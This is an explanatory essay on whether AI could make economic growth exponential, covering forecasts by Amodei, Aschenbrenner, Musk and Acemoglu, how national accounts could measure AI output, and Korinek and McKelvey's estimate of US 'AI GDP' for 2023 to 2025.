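# Can AI's economic output grow exponentially, and how would an "AI GDP" be measured?

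## What is claimed about AI and growth, and the arithmetic behind it

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in gross domestic product (GDP), which has averaged a few percent in the richest countries for more than a century. Several people who build AI systems expect AI to raise growth to 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. Most economists who have published estimates expect far less, in some cases an effect too small to notice in the statistics. In May 2026 the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimated how much AI itself currently produces, using a measure they named "AI GDP", the value added by AI computation. Understanding that estimate or the growth forecasts requires some national accounting.

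### Counting output once

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. Korinek defined it more loosely on the podcast Clearer Thinking, as "the total value of the goods and services that the economy produces". His version omits the word "final", which matters a lot for AI.

In an economy with one farmer, one miller and one baker, the farmer buys nothing and sells wheat to the miller for $30. The miller grinds it and sells the flour to the baker for $50. The baker sells 100 loaves to households for $100. Sales total $180, but households get only $100 worth of bread, because the price of the bread includes the price of the flour, which includes the price of the wheat. Wheat and flour are intermediate inputs, which businesses buy and use up in making something else. To avoid counting them twice, statisticians measure each producer's value added, which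 is its output minus its intermediate inputs. That is $30 for the farmer, $20 for the miller and $50 for the baker. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy, which in this case is $100, the same as the value of the bread.

Now suppose the baker pays $5 a year for an AI service that schedules the ovens, and nothing else changes. If the AI firm buys no inputs, its value added is $5, the baker's falls to $45, and GDP is still $100. The AI firm has gone from no revenue to $5 without any growth in the economy. GDP rises only if the service helps the baker make more or better bread, or frees someone to make something else.

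Nominal GDP, which is GDP at current prices, can rise because of higher prices as well as higher output. Suppose that next year the baker sells 110 loaves at $1.10 each. Nominal GDP rises 21 percent to $121. Bread costs 10 percent more, so the deflator (the price index used to remove price changes) is 1.10. Dividing $121 by 1.10 gives real GDP of $110, so real growth is 10 percent. People who forecast AI-driven growth seldom specify real GDP, but their forecasts mean little otherwise, since inflation alone can produce any nominal growth rate.

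In an economy that makes only one kind of bread, real GDP is just a count of loaves. Growth is harder to measure when the second year includes goods that did not exist in the first. Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist, told the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Loaves and chatbots have no natural common unit, so the growth rate depends partly on how statisticians value new and improved products. An economy in which AI changes what people buy, and not only how much, will have a less definite growth rate than one that makes only bread.

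### Linear, exponential and superexponential

An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year grows linearly. Its percentage growth rate shrinks, because the same 2 is a smaller part of a larger total. An economy that adds 2 *percent* every year grows exponentially. After *t* years at a growth rate *g*, output is

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 + g)^t

and the time it takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), about 35 years at 2 percent. The doubling time is the same whether the economy is small or large. In ordinary speech "exponential" often means "very fast", but a savings account that pays half a percent also grows exponentially.

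Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Suppose the growth rate is always proportional to the size of the economy and starts at 2 percent. The first doubling then takes 25 years. By then the rate has doubled too, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after it 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, at which point the model's output is infinite. Economists call such a point a singularity. No real economy could reach one, so any model that contains a singularity must fail before that date.

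World output has followed something like the early part of this pattern. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long it took to double, using estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Then the acceleration stopped. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one in progress when the post was written had already lasted more than 20.

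In the richest countries, output per person has grown more steadily, by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. At that rate, output per person rises almost elevenfold in 120 years. Output therefore already grows exponentially, and the dispute is over whether AI will raise the growth rate, by how much, and whether the rate would then keep rising. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth in total world output of more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and judges it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

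### What people have predicted

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made predictions at the lower end of the industry's range. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he spoke of something like 10 to 15 percent growth a year, as the economists Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, "I think we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". He ruled out 300 percent, a figure based on his estimate that compute, the calculating capacity of AI chips, triples each year (strictly, a tripling is growth of 200 percent). He also worried that growth might be uneven, with perhaps 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places connected to it, and not much change elsewhere.

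Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in June 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast growth rates of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Later quotations often omit the second half, although two doublings in a year would be 300 percent growth, ten times the 30 percent figure. The forecast depends on AI systems outdoing people at all mental work and then solving robotics. Aschenbrenner adds that regulation, social resistance and a preference for human nannies would slow growth in overall GDP.

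In a widely shared post that Elon Musk endorsed, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas, who quoted the post in September 2026, take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, which would make the economy 1,024 times as large by the end of the decade. The wording also allows for slower growth, because it does not specify how often the economy would double. Two doublings over the decade would need growth of about 15 percent a year, which is within Amodei's range.

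Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made several predictions that do not fit together well. On December 24, 2025, Musk wrote that double-digit growth was coming to the United States "within 12 to 18 months", which means between December 2026 and June 2027, and that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years", if "applied intelligence" is a fair proxy for growth, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. On September 9, 2026, Musk wrote that AI and robots would "more than double the global economy in less than 10 years" (quoted in Phillips, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, 2026). Doubling in exactly ten years takes growth of 7.2 percent a year, so this claim implies a somewhat higher rate. Nine days later, Musk guessed that AI "roughly doubles US GDP growth next year from ~2% to ~4%", and added "Maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push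 US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Doubling the growth *rate* is very different from doubling the economy, but the forecast is still bold. The Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027, published two days before the post, was 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

At a G20 meeting of finance ministers and central bankers in September 2026, Musk roughly estimated that AI might make the world economy 20 to 30 percent larger, adding $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, according to 杨's *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A chart on the same site, 华尔街见闻's *AI能让全球经济增长30%，机器人再放大10倍*, turned this into growth of 20 to 30 percent *every year*. The chart confuses the economy's size with its growth rate, which is easy to do because GDP is itself an amount per year. An economy that is permanently larger produces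 the extra trillions annually without growing any faster. If AI makes the economy 30 percent larger over a decade, it adds about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth, whereas an economy that grows 30 percent every year for a decade ends up almost 14 times as large.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is at the low end. In an April 2024 draft, quoted in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), he used the share of tasks that AI could do profitably to estimate "no more than a 0.71% increase in total factor productivity" over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. He thought the ten-year total was more likely to be below 0.53 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so the effect on GDP could be somewhat larger once firms invest more. The forecasts by banks, consultancies and public institutions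 in Cunningham's list are mostly between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The estimate from Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, falls within that band. He said at Harvard in September 2026 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth in US labour productivity, as reported by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. That would roughly double the 1.7 percent long-run growth that the Congressional Budget Office projects, but it is still far below what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects. But McCrory assumes today's models and today's ways of using them, while Amodei has in mind much more capable systems a few years away.

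Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner also disagree partly because they have different expectations of what AI will be able to do. The disagreement with Moll and Imas is about economics. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline and list several conditions that would all have to hold for growth to go much higher.

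### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas advise anyone tempted by a growth forecast to begin with a level. Ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, settle on a multiple, and only then work out the yearly rate. If the multiple is *M* and the number of years is *T*, the rate is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

Doubling real income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Increasing it tenfold takes 16.6 percent, slightly above the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent. At that rate, a household earning $80,000 today would have a real income of $800,000 by the early 2040s. After another 15 years, real incomes would be a hundred times what they are now.

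| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | Richest countries since 1900, per person |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.8 times | Musk's guess for the US in 2027 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | "Twice as rich" in Moll and Imas |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | Bottom of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | Top of the range Amodei gave the *New York Times* |
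| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | "Ten times as rich" in Moll and Imas |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | Aschenbrenner's lower figure; threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times | Yearly doublings |

These calculations assume that the higher rate begins at once. It would more likely build up over time, so growth in later years would have to be even faster. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling in 15 years takes 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes almost 25 percent a year.

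Moll and Imas bet that most people would name much lower growth rates if asked about levels first, which seems likely, though they offer no survey evidence. Intuition about levels is not very reliable either. Someone in 1900 might well have dismissed the idea of the elevenfold rise in income that followed. Moll and Imas also say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. The levels check therefore cannot show that 15 percent is wrong, but it does make clear that a forecaster has to explain what people would buy with ten times the income and who or what would produce those goods and services.

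### The AI sector and the rest of the economy

Much of the confidence inside AI companies comes from their own sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. These figures help show how fast the AI sector is growing, but revenue at an AI firm is not the same as an addition to GDP, as the baker's $5 subscription shows. Measuring an "AI GDP" requires deciding what counts as AI output and correcting it for falling prices and better models.

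Amodei described Anthropic's revenue as growing about tenfold a year and told Patel that the curve obviously "can't go on forever", since "The GDP is only so large." Revenue of $10 billion growing tenfold a year would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, in four years. Growth has to slow before then, but it is unclear whether it will do so while AI is still a small industry or after it has become a very large one.

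A sector's direct contribution to growth in the whole economy is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If a sector with 0.1 percent of GDP triples in a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is within the normal variation of the statistics. If a sector with 5 percent of GDP tripled, it would add 10 points, provided the rest of the economy did not shrink as a result. For AI to produce double-digit growth, it must therefore either become a large part of the economy while still growing very fast or make the industries that use it much more productive.

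## Deciding what counts as AI output

Measuring AI's share of the economy requires first deciding which goods and services count as AI. Official statistics do not settle this, because the national accounts have no line for AI. Statisticians build GDP from supply and use tables, which list thousands of products, the industries that make them and the buyers who use them. The US tables are detailed enough to have separate entries for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. But they have no category that contains only AI, according to *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP.

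AI activity falls under many statistical headings. Chips count as semiconductor manufacturing, data centres as construction, rented computing as data processing, and the design of new models as research and development (R&D). When a bank or a law firm uses AI, any benefit appears in the output of banking or legal services. The companies involved also trade heavily with one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes model developers that build some of their computing capacity and buy or lease the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

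### One legal bill and four boundaries

Suppose a household pays a law firm $1,000 for advice. The law firm pays $100 to a legal software company for AI document review. The software company pays $60 to the developer of the model that reads the documents. The developer pays $40 to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company, which already owns its chips, pays $10 for electricity. Nobody buys anything else.

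| Company | Revenue | Bought from others | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Legal software company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Law firm | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| Total | $1,210 | $210 | $1,000 |

GDP is $1,000, the price of the advice. "AI output" can be anything from $55 to $1,000, depending on where the boundary lies.

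| Boundary | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by model developers | The developer's revenue | $60 |
| Whole supply chain, adding revenues | Cloud company, developer and software company | $200 |
| Whole supply chain, adding value added | The same three companies | $90 |
| All output made with the help of AI | The law firm's advice | $1,000 |
| AI computation alone | The law firm's payment for AI, minus electricity and the AI companies' wages | $55 |

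Sales by model developers are the easiest to find, because the companies often announce them or tell investors. Carollo and colleagues say these sales are now a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. However, $40 of the developer's $60 pays for computing that another company supplied, and the figure leaves out the software company that turned the model into a legal product. The measure also works better for OpenAI, which mainly sells access to its models, than for Google and Meta, which put theirs into search engines and social networks that earn money from advertising. There is no obvious way to tell how much of that revenue comes from the models.

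A boundary around the whole supply chain, from chips to finished services, includes the data centres, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) calls the backbone of the AI ecosystem. This is the natural choice for anyone interested in where the money goes, but adding up revenues can lead to double counting, as with the wheat, flour and bread. The revenues of the cloud company, the developer and the software company total $200, although the law firm paid only $100 for AI, and that total includes the cloud company's $40 three times. Adding OpenAI's revenue to what Microsoft earns by renting computers to OpenAI makes the same mistake. Adding up value added avoids it and gives $90. The remaining $10 went to the power company, which would be inside the boundary if the supply chain included electricity.

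A chip that runs for several years is an investment, so its sale adds to GDP in the year when a domestic factory makes it. The cloud company then recovers the chip's price from its customers, and that money is part of its own value added in later years. Over the chip's life, a supply-chain total therefore includes its cost twice, even if the total adds up value added rather than revenues. The same is true of every kind of machine in GDP, because "gross" means that statisticians do not subtract wear and tear. But it matters more for equipment that goes out of date quickly, as AI chips do.

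Counting all output made with the help of AI should eventually include AI's benefits, but it also credits AI with the work people did. If a law firm used a chatbot once to check a date, all of the firm's revenue would count, and as more firms adopt AI, this measure approaches GDP itself. Highfill and colleagues give a similar example, in which a software designer pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the finished program for $100. They point out that valuing the AI at $25, which they find "tempting", ignores any productivity gain from using it. That gain would be part of the designer's profits, but separating it from the rest would require knowing what the designer would have produced without AI, and national accounts only record what people bought and sold.

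*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) draws the last boundary by treating AI as an island that trades with the human economy, and subtracting everything the island has to import, including labour. If the cloud company, the developer and the software company pay $35 in wages between them, subtracting those wages and the $10 of electricity from the law firm's $100 leaves $55. That $55 covers the cost of the chips, the return on the model and the software, and profit.

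This boundary keeps human work out of the total, which would be useful if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. Korinek and McKelvey also start from the amount of computing rather than sales, so they can include AI that companies give away or use themselves. But their measure leaves out wages, which ordinary value added includes, so dividing it by US GDP understates AI's share compared with industries such as airlines or banking. Their estimate also depends on profit margins and the split between training and inference, neither of which AI companies report in much detail.

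### AI that nobody sells separately

Some AI never has a price of its own. If the law firm's own programmers built the document review tool, no AI company would have any revenue from it, and the first boundary would exclude it. The national accounts do include such work. Highfill and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that spends $50 on AI research and another $50 turning the result into customer service software for its own use. BEA records both as investment, which adds $100 to GDP even though no customer has paid for either. But BEA counts the $100 under R&D and software, without identifying it as AI.

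Bundling causes a different problem. If the maker of the law firm's word processor adds an AI assistant and keeps the price the same, sales do not change and there is no separate AI purchase to record. If it raises the price by 10 percent, part of the increase may reflect other improvements or higher profits. A statistician could compare the price with that of a similar product without AI, but such products become harder to find as AI features become standard. Korinek and McKelvey's approach would include the computing the assistant uses, whatever the customer pays.

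### How BEA would build an AI account

BEA already publishes satellite accounts for themes that span several industries. These accounts regroup national accounts data without changing headline GDP. One puts the digital economy at 10.0 percent of US GDP in 2022, and another puts the marine economy at 1.8 percent. The two figures can't be added together, because the same product can belong to more than one satellite account. An AI account would overlap with the digital one.

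Highfill and colleagues describe how to build an AI account with the same method. It follows the supply-chain boundary and has three steps:

1. Choose the product categories in the supply and use tables that contain AI. They suggest chips, software, computer and data services, and R&D.
2. Estimate the AI share of each category, using outside data.
3. Use the tables to work out which industries produced that output, and how much value added, employment and pay went with it.

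Even with a perfect figure for the AI share, the third step could go wrong. Suppose the software industry sells $500 billion of software and outside data put the AI share at 8 percent, or $40 billion. If the industry spends 40 percent of its revenue on inputs from other companies, and statisticians assume that AI software is typical, they will estimate its value added at $24 billion. But AI developers buy a lot of computing. If they actually spend 70 percent of their revenue on inputs, their value added is $12 billion. The other $12 billion belongs to their suppliers, and an account that also included the suppliers' AI output would count it twice.

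The second step is the hardest, for different reasons in each category. US trade data have dozens of semiconductor categories, but these combine AI chips with other chips. IDC, a private firm, sells estimates of AI hardware revenue, but BEA might not be able to afford them. Nvidia and other chip companies publish their revenue, but their reports may not separate US production from foreign production, and only US production counts toward US GDP.

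For software and computer services, Highfill and colleagues suggest using the number of people in AI-related jobs, such as data scientists, software testers and database architects. Since these people also do other work, the count might serve as a ceiling, but not a very reliable one, because many of the people who build AI systems have more general titles, such as software engineer.

R&D looks more promising because the government already asks companies about it. In a 2019 National Science Foundation survey, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research. The foundation has not asked about AI consistently since, but it could add the questions again. Government research spending is harder to total because it is scattered across the budget documents of separate agencies.

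Highfill and colleagues leave data centre construction off their main list, but accept that one could argue for including it. Data centres also host websites, email and company records, so including a building would require estimating how much of it is used for AI.

The OECD has tried something close to the second step for the European Union, though for investment rather than output. The working paper *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) multiplies existing investment figures by "AI intensity coefficients" derived from patents, university programmes and workforce data. The method can compare countries without new surveys, but it is less suited to establishing a total, because the share of patents that involve AI is not the same as the share of spending that goes to AI.

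### What the new international rules change

Most countries calculate GDP under a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2008 version does not mention AI, although it counts software and R&D as assets. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts, 2025* keeps the same basic framework and adds guidance on digital products. A draft of its digital chapter, *Digitalisation*, classifies AI as a special type of software. It renames the asset class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report AI within it as a separate "of which" item.

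That item would be the first official line for AI in many countries, but it would cover only AI that counts as an asset, and most businesses rent AI. The draft treats cloud computing mainly as an intermediate input, and the *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes mentioning AI computing services there. The law firm's $100 subscription would therefore not appear in the new AI line.

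The length of the contract can change this. Under the draft rules, a software licence that lasts more than a year is an asset, and so, for practical reasons, is a one-year licence that renews automatically. If the law firm paid its $100 for a three-year licence, the payment would count as investment. GDP that year would then be $1,100 ($1,000 of advice and $100 of software), although the same money had changed hands. A shift between licences and subscriptions could therefore change both GDP and measured AI investment without any change in how much AI people use.

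When AI is built into a machine, statisticians count it as part of the machine. In *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note behind the new rules, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives the example of a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor. Statisticians record the tractor's whole price as equipment. This is practical because the buyer sees only one price, but the AI line will miss much of the AI in robots and vehicles. The omission will grow if AI spreads through robotics, as some of the most optimistic growth forecasts assume.

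The 2025 rules also count data as an asset when a business uses it in production for more than a year. This creates a new risk of double counting, because developers use data to train models. If a company records $30 of training data as an asset and also includes it in the cost of its model, its recorded investment is $30 too high. The working group therefore recommended leaving training data out of the value of AI that companies build for themselves. The draft chapter makes an exception for data that a company assembles only to produce one AI program and cannot use again.

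Under the recommendation, the same model can still have a higher recorded value if a company buys it than if the company builds it. Strassner explains in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that statisticians value AI that a company buys at its market price and AI that it builds at cost. The market price can be higher because the seller has to recover the cost of the training data.

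BEA has started work on the data part. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón estimates that treating companies' own data as an asset would have raised US growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. Companies use this data for many purposes besides AI, so the estimate covers more than AI's contribution. The small effect suggests that changing the definition of investment alone would not raise ordinary growth to anywhere near 10 percent.

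A lack of data may be the obstacle to reporting AI on its own line. When the United Nations consulted countries on the proposal, some doubted that they could find the data to report software, AI and databases separately.

### Measuring use while waiting for better accounts

*Counting AI*, a Brookings Institution essay, proposes a faster substitute. AI companies already track how many tokens (small pieces of text) their models process. A "Generative AI Intensity Index" would convert this activity and other uses, such as image generation, into a common unit and break it down by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the measurement and privacy rules, and a task force from several agencies would oversee the index.

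The index would be much quicker to produce than a satellite account and would include AI that has no separate price. But it would measure how much people use AI, not what that use is worth. A thousand tokens of legal analysis would count the same as a thousand tokens of spam. The total would also rise if models wrote longer answers, a trend Korinek and McKelvey adjust for in their estimates. The index could help statisticians divide AI spending among industries, but it could not replace data on spending.

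For the longer term, Brookings wants four changes to official statistics:

- separate figures for AI chips, data centre equipment and cloud infrastructure, with tables that trace them across borders;
- a category for the AI services that businesses use, including an estimated value for tools they build themselves;
- surveys of which tasks workers do with AI;
- an account of AI's effects on unpaid work at home.

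The second item would show both the law firm's $100 and the legal software company's $60. Part of the argument for these reforms is that the accounts understate investment because they mostly treat companies' spending on building models and datasets as an operating cost. That claim is too broad for the United States, where BEA already counts in-house software and R&D as investment. It is more convincing for the time companies spend retraining staff and reorganising work around AI, which the accounts do not treat as an asset.

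No national statistical agency appears to have published a full AI account by early December 2026. The US version is still a proposal. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak repeated the proposal in April in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) and warned that new government data collections "would take many years". A February 2026 BEA paper by Highfill and Jon Samuels instead tests whether productivity and employment have changed differently in industries that use more AI, according to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026).

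Britain has gone further and committed to producing an account of AI. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics set out its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, after identifying the product categories relevant to AI. It still has to resolve several problems, including which country's output should include an AI service when the user, the servers and the model's owner are in different countries. For now, dollar estimates of AI output have to come from outside the statistical agencies, and each researcher has to decide what to count.

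## Adding up AI GDP in dollars

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI GDP was about $251 billion in 2025, up from $42 billion in 2023. They calculated this from electricity use, chip rental prices and a few assumptions, not from company accounts. Since they published every component, anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in how large the AI economy looks. He says in the paper that he did the work in his other roles, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, most of the research was done before Korinek joined the company.

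### An island with no people

Korinek and McKelvey imagine an island with all the data centres and AI research labs but no people. It imports electricity, chips and human labour, and it exports answers.

Training a model produces nothing to export, but it improves the model's later answers, so it counts as investment in "model capital", like R&D in the national accounts. When a lab uses its own AI tools for research, that output is not an export because it stays on the island.

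Suppose the island exports $150 of answers, spends $100 on training, and imports $15 of power and labour plus $300 of new chips. Training and chips both count as investment, so exports and investment total $550. Subtracting $315 of imports gives a GDP of $235. Without the chips, investment and imports would each be $300 lower, and GDP would still be $235. A chip adds to AI GDP only later, through the computing it does. AI GDP therefore leaves out the construction of data centres, the part of the AI boom that is easiest to see in official statistics.

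### From electricity to computing

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. They then use the types of chip in those data centres and the power each type draws to work out how many hours the chips ran. If a data centre uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the chips ran for a million hours in total. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that computing is worth $2 million. They apply the rental price even when a company owns its chips, just as statisticians estimate a rent for people who own their homes.

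This method gives US spending on AI computing of $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figure is partly a forecast.

The method holds the rental price of each type of chip constant over the three years, at the lowest contract rate available. If rents for existing chips fell by 20 percent in 2025, spending grew by 94 percent that year rather than 142 percent. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes a steep fall in the cost of AI chips in recent years, but part of any such fall comes from newer, faster chips, which the method already takes into account. Korinek and McKelvey also mention that the price of computing has been rising lately, which would mean the method understates growth in spending.

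As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. They report that the two agree once they allow for the difference in geography, but the worldwide estimate grew 291 percent in 2024, while the US estimate grew 145 percent. If both are right, the US share of world spending on AI computing fell by more than a third in one year. That seems unlikely, so at least one of the estimates is probably well off for 2023 or 2024.

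### Completing the sum

Korinek and McKelvey lack data on how computing is divided between training and inference, so they assume an equal split. They value training at the cost of its computing and assume that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use. The markup is the return on the model and the software around it.

They then subtract the imports. They estimate the power bill from industrial electricity prices, and data centre wages from an assumed number of staff per unit of floor space. They set the wages of the people who build and run AI services at 10 percent of inference computing, which they call a first-pass figure.

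| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.46 | 45.23 | 109.58 |
| AI services | 27.69 | 67.84 | 164.38 |
| Minus data centre wages | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Minus electricity | 2.31 | 5.89 | 11.90 |
| Minus AI services wages | 1.85 | 4.52 | 10.96 |
| AI GDP | 41.93 | 102.49 | 250.72 |

AI GDP in current dollars grew by about 145 percent a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Korinek and McKelvey compare the 2025 figure with the revenue of US passenger airlines, which is about the same. But airline revenue includes wages and fuel, so AI would be larger in a like-for-like comparison.

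### Changing the assumptions

The whole calculation fits in one line. If *C* is spending on computing, *s* the share that goes to inference, *m* the markup and *E* the cost of electricity and data centre wages, then

AI GDP = C × [1 + s × (m − 1.1)] − E

The 1.1 is the $1 of investment lost when a dollar of computing moves from training to inference, plus the 10 cents of added wages that must be subtracted. At a markup of 1.5, the move raises AI GDP by 40 cents.

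| Assumption changed | AI GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $251 billion |
| 30 percent of computing goes to inference | $233 billion |
| 70 percent of computing goes to inference | $268 billion |
| Markup of 1.0 | $196 billion |
| Markup of 2.0 | $306 billion |
| Rental prices 20 percent lower | $198 billion |
| Rental prices 20 percent higher | $303 billion |

The split between training and inference matters much less than the markup or the rental prices. Errors can also add up, as when a 70 percent inference share and a markup of 2.0 together put AI GDP at $345 billion. A review of the paper, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, proposes giving ranges of this kind in AI accounts, which would show the uncertainty better than a single figure given to the nearest ten million dollars.

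OpenAI's finances for 2025 offer a rough check on the assumptions. The company spent $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", which is probably mostly inference, and paid Microsoft $10.59 billion out of its R&D budget, according to the technology site TechSpot. If both sums went entirely to computing, inference made up 41 percent of the total. Using that share for the whole country would lower AI GDP only to $243 billion.

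The markup also fits OpenAI. The research firm Sacra puts the company's gross margin at 33 percent, so it charged about 1.5 times its direct costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and spent $4 billion on inference, which is also a ratio of 1.5. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Korinek and McKelvey based their markup on Epoch AI's data, and markups at Google or Meta may differ from OpenAI's.

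The deduction for wages looks too small. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. Salespeople and advertising come from the human economy, so they should count as imports to the island too, along with offices, lawyers and licensed data. If these other imports and all the wages came to half the cost of inference computing, AI GDP would be $207 billion.

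The growth rate of AI GDP depends less on the assumed split and markup than its level does. The estimate uses the same split and markup in all three years, so AI GDP grows at almost exactly the same rate as spending on computing, whatever their values. But the true values may have changed, which would make this growth rate wrong. AI GDP grew by 100 percent if the true markup fell from 2.0 in 2024 to 1.5 in 2025, and by 214 percent if it rose from 1.0 to 1.5.

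A steady ratio of revenue to computing seems a fair assumption for 2023 to 2025, at least for OpenAI, but it may not last. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about tenfold over that period while its computing capacity rose 9.5-fold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* (2026). An equal split and a markup of 1.5 imply 75 cents of revenue for every dollar of computing. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic earned a little under 70 cents per dollar of computing in the last quarter of 2025 but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the figure for the third quarter at $1.72. The computing in this ratio includes training, so the ratio is not a markup. It could have risen because Anthropic made more on each answer or because it used more of its chips to serve customers. Either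 way, an estimate for 2026 that kept the old assumptions could be far too low.

### Failed models, worn-out chips and human researchers

Some of the other choices concern what AI GDP should mean, so better data would not settle them. Since training counts at cost, a $1 billion training run adds $1 billion to AI GDP whether it produces a leading model or one that the company throws away. National accounts treat in-house R&D the same way, but training is 44 percent of AI GDP, so wasted spending could make the total much too high. If a quarter of the training in 2025 produced nothing useful, the island's true output was $27 billion lower than the total shows.

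The total excludes researchers' salaries. The national accounts would include them in the cost of R&D, but on the island they are an import, so they would cancel out even if the estimate included them. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, according to TechSpot, and the $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft is roughly the part that AI GDP would count. If a lab replaces $5 billion of researchers with $5 billion of computing and gets exactly the same model, ordinary investment in R&D does not change, but AI GDP rises by $5 billion, minus the extra electricity. Because AI GDP excludes human work, it can grow without anyone getting more or better AI.

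Like ordinary GDP, AI GDP does not subtract wear and tear. For whole countries, statisticians also publish net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation. The gap between the two would be unusually large for AI, because chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully.

Korinek and McKelvey give no depreciation rate, so any net figure is only illustrative. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, earns $10,000 a year in rent and is worthless after five years. It loses $6,000 of value a year, or 60 percent of the rent. If that is typical, depreciation was $132 billion of the $219 billion spent on computing in 2025, and net AI GDP was $119 billion. If chips last only four years, net AI GDP was $86 billion.

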